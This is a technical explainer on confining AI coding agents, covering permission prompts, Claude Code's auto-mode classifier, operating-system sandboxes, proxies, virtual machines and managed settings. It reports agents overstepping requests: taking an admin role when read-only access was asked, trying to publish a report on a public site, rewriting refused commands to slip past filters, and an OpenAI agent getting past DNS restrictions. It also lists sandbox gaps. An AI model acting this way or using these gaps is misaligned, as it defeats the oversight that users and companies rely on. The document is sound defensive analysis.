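Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. This can stop a mistake that develops over several steps, but it may come too late when a single command deletes something.

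### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic first responded to approval fatigue with an operating-system sandbox, which removed most of the prompts. It then built auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most approvals. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions never reach the classifier, including file reads and edits inside the project. Most shell commands do reach it, because auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool output, which might contain injected instructions.

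The decision has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers yes or no. If it flags an action, the model evaluates it again, this time with reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%.

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. That figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

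*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found a much worse result. It used 128 requests for tasks such as deleting old branches and restarting services, deliberately made ambiguous so that consent would be hard to judge. Of the 142 resulting actions that should have been blocked, auto mode let through 115 (81.0%). One reason is that 93 of the study's 253 actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped. A language model did the labelling, with some human checking. The result is consistent with Anthropic's 83% and shows how much the catch rate depends on how clearly the user has said what they want.

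Later tests by Anthropic were more favourable. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Attempts against the same models without the classifier succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test provides little evidence of what the classifier adds.

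In March 2026, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, objected that AI-based protections are non-deterministic and said he trusted a sandbox far more. After the August results, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation.

The choice of model also matters. Hegelich and colleagues tested a small local model as the judge on attacks and harmless tasks of their own design. It blocked every attack but also refused 98.3% of the harmless tasks. A fixed list of patterns blocked 43.9% of the attacks and none of the harmless tasks.

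### Settings read before the user trusted the folder

All these checks are controlled by configuration, some of which comes from the project the agent is about to work on. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts a folder before it starts work there. For a time, it asked too late to prevent some of the project's configuration from taking effect.

In the start-up flaw described earlier, Claude Code ran a hook before showing the trust question. Anthropic gives the example of a developer who downloads a repository to review a proposed change and receives the hook in the repository's settings file. Companies can use hooks to inspect an agent's commands, but this hook would have run a stranger's command with the developer's full authority. Neither a classifier nor an approval prompt would have helped, because the command did not come from a tool call by the model.

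Anthropic fixed this flaw and two like it, and advises developers of similar products to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as they would a request from the internet.

Claude Code now applies a project's allow rules only after the user has trusted the folder. It applies the project's deny and ask rules even before then, since they can only restrict the agent. The trust prompt still appears only in interactive sessions, not when a script runs Claude Code with "claude -p". For these automated runs, Anthropic tells users to decide in advance what an unfamiliar repository may run. One option is to load only the user's own settings.

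### What these checks do well

Many accidents can be recognized from the command text. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a production database. These were not attacks and nothing was disguised, so a rule or approval prompt that catches the usual form of such a command can prevent real damage.

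The agent's program can also tell the model why an action was refused, whereas a kernel normally returns only an error, which the agent may mistake for a fault to fix. When a user rejects an action and adds a comment, Claude Code passes the comment to the model as the reason. When the classifier blocks an action, the model receives the reason and is told to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

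A classifier can also judge whether an action fits the request. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A kernel rule could not have, because a read-only role and an administrative one can be assigned with the same program, connection and credentials. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A network rule could have blocked that site for everyone, but only a check that takes the request into account can distinguish this upload from one the user wanted.

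This ability depends on the request being genuine, which it was not in the phishing exercise described earlier.

### Do command checks catch the failures that occur?

*Draw the Line* makes a stronger case for checking commands. Acolyte's developer says that such checks catch "the actual failure mode", because models run commands such as "cat", "grep" and "ls" along with build commands, and do not write scripts that steal credentials. Acolyte removes one weakness described above by starting programs directly, without a shell, so nothing reinterprets the text after the check. It also resolves every path in the arguments to its real location, blocks those outside the project, and withholds most environment variables from the programs it starts.

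The developer acknowledges that Acolyte does not notice when a script opens a file outside the project, but says the gap has not caused real problems. The essay gives no counts to support this. Acolyte records the attempts it blocks, but a file opened inside a script leaves no such record, so the log cannot show whether this has happened. Build commands, which the developer lists among those that models usually run, also execute project code that the check does not read.

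Evidence from other agents supports the same conclusion. Running scripts is evidently part of ordinary work, since so many Claude Code users have allowed interpreters in advance. Acolyte's check would have allowed most of the accidents in Anthropic's log, because deleting a remote branch or changing a production database need not involve a file outside the project. In tests by Ji and colleagues that involved no attacker, more than a third of the actions were file edits that bypassed the classifier.

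The claim is plausible for an agent that mistakenly names a file outside its project. This error is probably common, and Acolyte handles it well. The claim does not hold for errors inside the project or on remote services, or for an agent that follows injected instructions. Acolyte also does not protect a credential file from a script or build tool that opens the file directly.

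## How operating-system sandboxes and virtual machines confine a process

Programs reach files and the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An operating-system sandbox applies its limits to those calls, so a script that opens a credential file is subject to the same limits however the command that started it was worded. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this kind of enforcement because an agent's own program can check a tool call before it runs but can't control the subprocess that the call starts.

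### One file read and one network connection

Suppose that the agent runs "npm test" in a sandbox, and that the tests load a malicious library. The library tries to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The read goes through three steps:

1. The library asks the kernel to open ~/.aws/credentials.
2. The kernel checks the file's ordinary permissions. The process runs under the developer's account, so it passes.
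3. The kernel checks the sandbox rules attached to the process. If they do not permit this path, the library receives an error and no data.

The library must also request a connection from the kernel before it can send anything. Ordinary permissions seldom restrict outgoing connections, so whether the kernel allows one depends on the sandbox rules. Many sandboxes allow connections only to a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of hosts before forwarding traffic.

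The outcome depends on the sandbox's rules, and the defaults differ between products. Nav's sandbox, cplt, blocks ~/.aws, so the read fails. But it allows connections to almost any public host on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it. According to Anthropic, it then lets commands read almost the whole computer, including any credential file that nobody has blocked. Its list of allowed hosts starts empty, so the connection normally needs approval. cplt would usually stop this theft at the read and Claude Code's sandbox at the connection, but a careless exception at that step would let it through.

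### Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and namespaces

On macOS, agents use Seatbelt, a built-in sandbox. A tool writes a profile, which is a list of rules in Seatbelt's own language, and the sandbox-exec program starts a command under that profile. The rules can match paths by pattern. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a pattern rule to deny writes to any project's Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments.

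*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why Cursor chose Seatbelt. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers, which package a program with its own view of a Linux system, would have limited agents to Linux programs. Virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

Linux offers several mechanisms, which sandbox tools combine:

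- Landlock restricts files. A tool lists the directories and files that a process may read, write or execute, and the kernel refuses the rest. It has existed since kernel version 5.13 and can also restrict TCP connections by port since version 6.7.
- Seccomp filters system calls. It can block whole kinds of request, such as creating a certain type of network socket. A seccomp filter has no easy access to file paths, so it cannot replace Landlock.
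- Namespaces give a process its own view of part of the system, such as the files, the running processes or the network. Bubblewrap is a tool that sets them up. If it leaves a directory out of the view, the process cannot find that directory at all. It can also make a directory visible but read-only.

Sandbox tools usually generate the rules from settings. Cursor combines workspace and administrator settings with a user's list of files the agent should ignore. Claude Code merges its sandbox settings with its permission rules. cplt looks for installed developer tools and generally writes rules only for directories that exist.

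The tool applies the rules before the confined program starts. On Linux, cplt creates a new process, applies Landlock and seccomp to it, and only then loads Copilot into it, so Copilot never runs without the limits.

When Copilot starts npm, the kernel applies the same restrictions to npm and to the test runner that npm starts. Seatbelt likewise covers every process descended from the command it started. A process under Landlock or seccomp can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

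*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) presents CompGuard, a Linux defence that gives each tool different permissions. A process cannot regain access it has lost, so CompGuard keeps its supervisor outside the sandbox and starts a fresh worker process for each turn.

Some programs have their own sandbox, which may not work inside another. macOS does not support nested sandbox-exec sandboxes, so cplt turns off the sandbox that the build tool Gradle has used since version 8.8. On Linux, cplt's seccomp filter blocks the calls that the Chromium browser needs to create namespaces. Nav tells developers who run browser tests to disable Chromium's sandbox and rely on cplt's.

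### Which parts of an agent run inside

cplt confines the whole agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs and the processes those commands start. Its tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and its hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore does not stop Claude's own Read tool. In the Gemini CLI runs described earlier, a file tool refused what a shell command could do. Here the gap can run the other way.

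NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts. Anthropic similarly suggests that users who want one boundary around all of these parts run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox program that its built-in sandbox is built on.

A sandbox can be turned on and still not work. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, a default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, although a setting can make the program exit instead. Anthropic therefore advises users to test the sandbox by asking Claude to try commands that should be blocked. Typing those commands at Claude Code's own shell prompt is not a reliable test, because they usually run outside the sandbox.

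### Windows

Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and it will not start there if a company has set it to exit when the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, the version of the Windows Subsystem for Linux that runs a real Linux kernel. Cursor also runs its Linux sandbox inside WSL2. Haugland explains that existing Windows sandboxing mechanisms mostly suit browsers and do not support general developer tools. Cursor is working with Microsoft on better ones.

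WSL2 can also start Windows programs by passing the request to the Windows host through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. Programs started this way run on the host, outside the Linux sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox can block the socket only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter, so a company that relies on WSL2 should confirm that the filter is present.

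### The limits of cplt

Landlock works only by granting access. A rule that allows access to a directory also allows access to everything below it, and no later rule can block part of it. The agent needs the project directory, so on Linux it can also read the .env files there, where developers often keep secrets. Nav's summary table marks these files as blocked by the kernel, but according to its list of limitations, this is true only on macOS. Landlock also cannot hide a Maven or Cargo credential file when the build needs the rest of its directory. cplt's option to deny a path has no effect on Linux.

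Bubblewrap closes some of these gaps. Where it is installed, cplt uses it to make the Git hooks and cplt's own policy file read-only, but Nav says the project's Git configuration stays writable with or without Bubblewrap. Cursor deals with the same limit by placing the project in a layered filesystem and covering each ignored file with an unreadable copy. Finding and covering those files is the slowest part of its Linux sandbox.

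The macOS version has stronger file rules but depends on a tool that Apple no longer recommends. Haugland dates the deprecation of Seatbelt to 2016 and notes that Chrome still uses it. Nav acknowledges that Apple could remove sandbox-exec from a future release. Sudden removal seems unlikely after a decade of continued support, but a company has no guarantee that it won't happen.

### Why cplt reads policy from the last commit

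A repository can carry its own cplt policy in a file called .cplt.toml, in the same directory where the agent works. cplt reads the version of this file in the last Git commit, so an uncommitted edit has no effect. If cplt read the file from disk, an agent could edit it in one session and begin the next with looser rules.

This alone would not be enough, because cplt lets the agent make commits. The file therefore has two parts. The first lists paths and environment variables to deny, and cplt applies it automatically because it can only make the sandbox stricter. The second proposes permissions, such as access to Docker or to a port on the laptop, which take effect only after the developer accepts them. cplt ties the acceptance to a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, so any later change to the file cancels the acceptance.

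On Linux machines without bubblewrap, the policy file stays writable, so an agent could apparently edit it and commit the change. The developer would still have to approve a new permission, but Nav describes no approval step for removing a denial. The change would at least appear in the commit history.

Nav argues more broadly that a rule about a project's secrets belongs in the project's repository, where colleagues can review it and everyone who clones the project receives it. Policy in one developer's home directory has neither advantage. Nav mentions other tools that keep policy in the repository, but identifies none that reads it from the last commit.

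Claude Code reads its project settings from disk, and its sandbox stops shell commands from changing those files, even when a broader rule allows writes to the directory. The permission system has a separate list of protected files for Claude's own editing tools.

### Making the proxy the only exit

A sandbox can direct traffic to a proxy by setting environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. Many programs, including npm and curl, read these variables and connect through the proxy, but a program can ignore them. Unless the kernel also blocks direct connections, such a program can bypass the proxy's host list and log.

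cplt uses the variables by default. The kernel separately limits outgoing connections to port 443, so a program that ignores the variables can still connect directly to any host on that port. On Linux kernels before 6.7 there is no port limit either. Nav's claim that nothing inside the sandbox can bypass the proxy is therefore too strong for the default configuration.

With an optional forced mode turned on, the claim is true on macOS, because the kernel then allows connections only to the proxy's port on the laptop itself. On Linux, the same mode blocks direct connections on port 443, but Nav acknowledges that a process can still connect to another machine that uses the proxy's port number, because Landlock filters by port number and not by address.

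Claude Code's sandbox forces traffic through the proxy whenever network isolation is on. On Linux, each command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and a relay carries traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. A program that doesn't use the proxy environment variables therefore cannot connect, even to an allowed host. This affects most database drivers and plain SSH, but it is safer than letting them bypass the proxy.

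Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, runs the agent in a virtual machine and enforces the network rules outside it, with a firewall in the host's kernel. The firewall drops the agent's traffic except for connections to one proxy, requests for a network address and diagnostic messages. Even an agent with full control of the virtual machine could not change the firewall. Winninger calls the system a prototype, and its network rules have not been systematically tested.

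The rules also have to cover the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns host names into addresses. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated servers. In a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past DNS filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A proxy can also check which address an allowed hostname resolves to. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused hostnames that resolve only to local addresses, such as the address where a cloud server gets its credentials. cplt makes a similar check. Nav's comparison of the two products is out of date where it says that Anthropic's lacks this protection. Neither proxy inspects encrypted traffic by default, so neither can detect what a program sends to an allowed host.

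### Virtual machines and the outer process

Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap all depend on the laptop's kernel, which the confined programs also use. NVIDIA points out that agents run arbitrary code by design, so a flaw in that kernel could give such code control of the whole machine. It recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, so code inside would also have to break out through the hypervisor. Winninger treats containers as a weaker boundary for similar reasons and uses them only for work that needs the graphics processor.

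Anthropic's Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, built on Apple's virtualisation framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. According to Anthropic, the system inside the virtual machine, called the guest, has its own Linux kernel, files and list of processes. The only parts of the host visible inside the guest are the folder the user has chosen and a folder of Claude settings. The user's credentials remain in the host's keychain. A rule against reading ~/.aws is unnecessary because that directory does not exist in the guest.

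The user can share a folder read-only, with full write access, or with permission to write but not delete. Anthropic warns that software has to follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise a link inside the shared folder could lead outside it.

Claude Code's boundary is weaker because the outer process described earlier can run a command without the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The developer decides in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. If an existing allow rule matches the command, however, the command runs unconfined with no prompt, even if someone wrote the rule only to avoid a routine question. An injected instruction could therefore lead to a command running outside the sandbox without a kernel flaw, if the retry is allowed in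 any of these ways. A setting turns these retries off.

Cowork's first version had no such outer process. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop to the host so that the agent could still help the user troubleshoot when the virtual machine failed.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the agent's code. That argument is convincing for the code, but the agent's loop now runs outside the virtual machine. Local tool servers do too. Anthropic moved them to the host because some needed to communicate with other programs there, and it treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

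A virtual machine has other drawbacks. Endpoint security software on the host cannot monitor activity inside it. Shah and Kathrotia put the start-up time of small virtual machines at 150 to 450 milliseconds, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for an ordinary process. NVIDIA considers the overhead modest next to the time a language model takes to respond, but Cursor found it unacceptable. The two views are compatible if a company starts one machine per session, since the delay then occurs once and not with every command.

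### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Much of this reduction follows from the design, since one of the sandbox's modes approves sandboxed commands automatically. The figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts do reduce approval fatigue, which matters for security.

Cursor found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Haugland does not compare the tasks or users in the two groups, so some of the difference may have causes other than sandboxing. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

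Cursor's agents initially kept repeating the same blocked command. The company changed the error output to show which restriction had blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more permission. The agents then did significantly better on its internal benchmark. The change probably makes agents more useful, but it also encourages more requests for exceptions.

### Measurements of CompGuard

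Shah and Kathrotia tested whether an agent would combine individually harmless tools into an attack. In one example, a tool that checks configuration files writes a report containing passwords, and another tool posts the report to an outside server. The main test ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on 280 such tasks in eight categories.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with no protection, with filters on command text but no kernel sandbox, and with all of CompGuard. The full system includes Landlock, seccomp, a forced proxy and software that tracks where sensitive data has gone.

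| Attack | No protection | Text filters only | Full CompGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight categories | 79.6% | 66.9% | 0.8% |
| Stealing credentials | 94.3% | 94.3% | 2.9% |
| Installing a Git hook | 97.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Injecting a shell command | 57.1% | 63.3% | 0.0% |

Text filters did as well as the full system against Git hooks, where the forbidden path is easy to recognise, but they did not help against shell injection. Shah and Kathrotia say the filters made shell injection worse, because the model rewrote a refused command in a form that the filter missed. On the 30 tasks that can be compared directly, however, successful attacks rose only from 17 to 19, which could easily be chance. There is much stronger evidence that the filters failed to prevent these attacks than that they increased them.

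Shah and Kathrotia attribute the last column's results on credential theft and three other categories to the data-tracking software rather than the kernel. In those attacks, each tool used only files and ports that its rules allowed. The paper does not report a test of the kernel sandbox alone, so it is uncertain how much confinement contributed. The remaining 0.8% comes from two runs. In one, 18 bytes reached a test listener on the same machine before CompGuard stopped the process. In the other, a script changed a settings file in the project.

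CompGuard added about 61 microseconds to each tool call. The agent solved 98 of 100 ordinary development tasks with it and 91 without it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest that quick refusals kept the agent from making long, useless attempts. They designed the attacks and the tasks as well as the defence, so the results need independent testing. CompGuard runs only on Linux and briefly needs administrator rights when it starts.

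### Files that later run outside the sandbox

A confined agent can write a file that an unconfined program runs later. For example, Git runs hooks, editors run task files, and agents run commands defined in their own settings. NVIDIA therefore considers it mandatory to block writes outside the project and writes to agent configuration files wherever they are. It adds that a malicious hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it.

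Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, shell start-up files, Git hooks and the settings directories of common editors, among other files. Users can lift this protection only by turning off file isolation altogether. Cursor blocks writes to a similar set of files, but cplt leaves VS Code's task files writable.

No such list can include the source code, tests and build scripts, because changing them is the agent's job. If the developer runs "npm test" in an ordinary terminal after the session, any code the agent wrote runs with the developer's full authority. Nav says that cplt does not protect against malicious code in the project, but its "cplt exec" command runs tests and builds under the same limits as the agent.

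Winninger gives the agent a read-only copy of the repository to clone. The developer later fetches the agent's branches by hand and decides which to merge. This lets the developer review the work first, but whatever they merge and run is no longer confined.

### Docker and other services outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a process can do but not what another program may do at its request. The best-known example is the Docker socket, which lets a process request a new container from the Docker service. The service runs outside the sandbox with extensive rights over the machine, so it can give the container access to files that the agent cannot open itself.

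cplt blocks the socket by default. For a project that needs a database, Nav suggests starting its container before the agent and allowing only the database's port. This keeps the database available without letting the agent create containers.

Docker does not work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic recommends excluding the necessary Docker commands from it. Excluded commands run with the developer's full access. They may also read a project file that specifies what Docker starts, and the agent can edit that file. Anthropic advises excluding as few Docker commands as possible.

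Other services create the same problem. On macOS, Apple Events let one program send instructions to another, and Claude Code blocks them because a sandboxed command could use them to start applications outside the sandbox. cplt blocks the SSH agent, a background program that holds the developer's keys and can use any of them to log in to a server.

### Builds that fail and the exceptions they need

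Development tools often need things that a strict sandbox refuses. The table gives common examples from Nav's and Anthropic's documentation.

| What fails | Why | Usual exception | What the exception permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some npm packages, in cplt | cplt blocks the scripts that packages run when npm installs them | Allow install scripts | Any package can run code during installation, still within the sandbox |
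| Next.js and Gradle builds, in cplt | Their processes communicate through random local ports | Allow all local ports | Connections to every service listening on the laptop |
| Playwright browser tests, in cplt | The browser is in a cache directory where cplt blocks programs from running | Allow that subdirectory | Any program placed there can run |
| GitHub and Google Cloud command-line tools on macOS, in Claude Code | They may fail to verify encrypted connections under Seatbelt | Exclude the tool from the sandbox | Full access, including the tool's stored credentials |
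| Database clients, in Claude Code | Most ignore the proxy variables | Exclude the command that uses the client | No file or network limits for that command |

cplt blocks programs from running in the shared temporary directory, which breaks Go's test command because it compiles a program there and then runs it. cplt now gives each session a private temporary directory where programs may run, and deletes it when the session ends. This lets Go's tests run without an exception for the shared directory.

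Other projects need several exceptions. For Gradle, Nav recommends allowing all local ports, programs in the system's temporary directories, and a channel through which Java test tools attach to a running program. These exceptions make the sandbox noticeably looser than the default.

The kind of exception matters as much as the number. If a command needs one more directory or host, Anthropic advises allowing only that directory or host, because the command then stays confined, whereas excluding the command removes all of the sandbox's limits. Claude Code decides whether an exclusion applies by matching the command's text, so a guardrail determines whether the command is confined. An exclusion pattern that covers an interpreter or a script in the project is especially risky, because Claude could write the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

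NVIDIA recommends asking for approval each time an action would cross the boundary and never storing the answer. That prevents an old approval from covering a later attack, but it brings back the repeated prompts that sandboxes reduce. Nav's committed proposals let colleagues see an exception before developers accept it, but a developer can set most of the same exceptions in a personal configuration file that no colleague would review.

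## What device management can enforce on a developer's laptop

If each developer installs a shim or settings file by hand, it will be missing from some laptops and out of date on others. Any program running under the developer's account, including the agent, can also change it. Mobile device management (MDM) can install the same file on every laptop, make an administrator account its owner so that the developer's programs cannot change it, and restore it if it goes missing.

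CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, publishes a script that installs its command-line tool in this way. The script is for Jamf Pro, a management system for Apple devices, which runs it as root. The installation has four steps:

1. An administrator approves one version of the tool and enters its number in Jamf, along with the hashes of that version's two archives.
2. On each Mac, the script checks the archive's hash, its contents and CodeRabbit's Apple signature before it replaces anything.
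3. The script puts the program in a system directory and creates a launcher, which belongs to root, for the commands "coderabbit" and "cr" in /usr/local/bin.
4. The script turns off the tool's own updates. When a new version appears, the tool tells the employee to contact the IT department.

Because the launcher belongs to root, an agent running under the developer's account cannot edit it. But on Unix-like systems, anyone who can write to a directory can normally replace the files in it, including files that belong to someone else. That is probably why CodeRabbit excludes Intel Macs on which the Homebrew package manager owns /usr/local.

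A company could install a launcher for a sandboxed agent in the same way as CodeRabbit's launcher, which is not itself a sandbox. Turning off updates would also prevent an updater from restoring the ordinary program, as happened with claude-sandbox.

Root ownership protects the launcher's contents but does not force anyone to use it. CodeRabbit requires administrators to remove any other installation that would take precedence over the managed command, and to check in an employee's terminal which file the command runs. If the employee later installs a second copy in their home directory, PATH order again determines which copy runs.

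A managed settings file avoids this problem because the agent opens the file itself, but it has no effect on programs that don't read it. Jamf advertises a service that delivers "OS-enforced managed settings" to AI tools. The operating system protects these settings from change, but each agent's own program has to apply them, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that the operating system does so.

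### Managed settings and which value wins

Coding agents combine settings from the user, the project and sometimes an administrator. The administrator's managed settings override the others and apply however the agent starts, so they cover far more launches than an alias or shim does. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads them in the terminal, in the VS Code and JetBrains extensions, in the desktop app's Code tab and in programs built with its Agent SDK. A second copy of Claude Code on the same laptop reads them too.

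The table compares four products. Cortex Code is Snowflake's agent for work with data, which the company now also calls CoCo.

| Product | Sources of an administrator's settings | How they combine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic's server or a company gateway; an MDM profile or the Windows registry; a file in a system directory | By default, the highest-ranked source supplies almost everything |
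| Codex | OpenAI's cloud service; a macOS MDM profile; a file named requirements.toml in a system directory | Each field comes from the highest-ranked source that sets it |
| Gemini CLI | Google's management console; a system settings file; a system directory of policy rules | Console controls override local settings, and administrators' rules outrank users' rules |
| Cortex Code | A file in a system directory; an MDM profile for account, sign-in and version rules | Managed restrictions outrank project and user settings |

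A company that turns on Claude Code's sandbox through an MDM profile can later lose that setting by accident. If somebody sets a default model in Anthropic's web console, which ranks higher, Claude Code takes its policy from the console and ignores the MDM profile, including the key that turns on the sandbox. Codex would instead fill the missing field from the lower-ranked source.

As an exception, Claude Code reads some keys from every administrator's source, including one that restricts network access to hosts on a managed list. Anthropic's list of these exceptions does not include the key that turns on the sandbox. Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can tell Claude Code to merge all the sources, and its status command names any source it skipped. Claude Code gives no other warning about skipped sources.

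Managed settings outrank a developer's own, but Anthropic explains that Claude Code merges lists from different levels, so a developer can add entries to a managed list but not remove them. Added entries are harmless in a deny list but can weaken the policy in an allow list. Administrators can set separate lock keys that make Claude Code ignore permission rules, network hosts or readable paths that do not come from an administrator.

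OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Codex reapplies the defaults at the next launch. If a developer chooses a value that a requirement forbids, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies them. If a company sets its sandbox mode only in the defaults, developers can still change it during a session.

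In Gemini CLI, a user's rule about tool calls cannot outrank an administrator's. Google's *Policy engine* gives the formula for a rule's rank as its tier number plus its priority divided by 1,000, with priorities from 0 to 999. The user tier is 4 and the administrator tier is 5, so a user's rule can reach at most 4.999, while an administrator's rule starts at 5.000.

Snowflake's documentation is inconsistent about whether managed settings override project settings. *CoCo CLI Settings* puts managed restrictions first, but *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* gives project settings the highest priority and lists managed settings last. The first order is more likely to be right because the page on managed settings also says that users cannot override them. A company that depends on managed settings taking priority should test this with a conflicting project file.

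### Missing and damaged policies

If the policy file is missing, these products generally run without it, which Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* calls unmanaged mode. MDM's ability to restore the file is therefore an important part of the control.

A damaged file is easier to notice. Cortex Code switches to a restrictive fallback and displays a banner. Claude Code does not start if it cannot parse a managed file, even when another source contains a valid policy.

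If an administrator tries to protect Claude Code's policy file by making it readable only by root, Claude Code can't read it, because it runs under the developer's account. Every session then starts without a policy unless another administrator-controlled source supplies one. The file should be writable only by root but readable by everyone.

Gemini CLI ignores its system policy directory unless root owns it and no other account can write to it. This stops an ordinary user from adding rules with administrator priority, but it also means that an MDM script that sets the wrong owner disables all the company's rules in that directory.

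Before version 2.1.283, a single invalid value in the sandbox settings could make Claude Code drop almost the whole sandbox block. Since that version, Claude Code has replaced most invalid true-or-false values there with the stricter option. The exception is the setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code drops this setting if its value is invalid, so that a typing error does not stop work on every laptop in the company. Agents may then run without a sandbox.

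### When the sandbox cannot start or a command asks to leave it

A policy that only turns the sandbox on doesn't determine what happens when the sandbox can't start or whether some commands may run outside it. Claude Code controls these with two separate settings, both permissive by default, as described in the previous section. To require the sandbox, a company has to enable it, set "failIfUnavailable" to true, and set "allowUnsandboxedCommands" to false.

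A developer can apparently still add to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code merges the developer's lists with the company's. Anthropic's documentation of managed settings mentions no way to lock this one. If the company permits retries outside the sandbox, it should at least set Claude Code to accept only managed permission rules, so that a developer's old allow rules cannot approve those retries.

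Cortex Code's managed setting "forceSandboxEnabled" forces sandboxing in the command-line program but not in the desktop application. Even in the command-line program, the agent can by default ask the developer for permission to run a command on the host if it is incompatible with the sandbox. Commands on an exclusion list always run on the host, subject to the usual permission checks.

Snowflake documents no managed key that turns off these requests or fixes the exclusion list. An administrator can block a command entirely with a deny rule, but the rule matches only the first word of the shell command. Snowflake describes the sandbox as experimental. On Linux, the sandbox depends on bubblewrap and two other programs, which MDM should install along with the policy.

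In Codex, an administrator can limit the sandbox modes to "read-only" and "workspace-write", so that no session can use the full-access mode. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, still in beta, with a managed list of allowed profiles. Codex denies any profile missing from the list, including profiles that future versions add. This is safer than a list of forbidden profiles, which would need an update whenever a new version added a profile that should be blocked.

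Individual commands can still run outside the session's sandbox. OpenAI says a reviewing agent can approve or deny requests for wider sandbox permissions in place of the user. When a workflow needs an exception, OpenAI recommends rules that match a command's opening words and allow the command, forbid it or require approval.

OpenAI's own setup uses these exceptions, which can lift the limits a managed requirement sets for a session when a command's text matches. OpenAI (2026) describes a managed policy that restricts Codex to the two sandboxed modes, and a comment in the policy says this requires Codex to operate inside the sandbox. The same article says that common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including those for viewing pull requests and inspecting a Kubernetes cluster, the system that runs a company's services. Inspecting the cluster doesn't change it, but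 can display stored secrets if the developer's account has access to them.

An administrator can narrow these exceptions. Managed command rules in Codex can only require a prompt or forbid a command, and the strictest matching rule applies. A company can therefore require a prompt for "git push" even if a developer's own rules allow it. These restrictions cover only the commands the company has listed.

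Updates to the agent can change what a policy does. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a third-party guide, reports that before version 0.150.0 the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when Codex could not determine whether its rules permitted it, and that they now deny access in that case. Version 0.149.0 removed an approval policy called "untrusted", which had prompted the user before every change, even inside the sandbox. An example policy in OpenAI's documentation from June 2026 still includes it, so a company that copied the example should test it before upgrading.

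On native Windows, Codex's managed rules against reading particular files apply to the agent's file tools but not to shell commands. Codex does block full-access mode where these rules exist so that it can enforce them.

In Gemini CLI, an administrator can stop users from entering the mode that skips approvals. Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* lists this and several controls on extensions and tool servers, but no control that requires a sandbox. To require one, an administrator has to use the system settings file described earlier, which Google says a user with sufficient privileges can modify.

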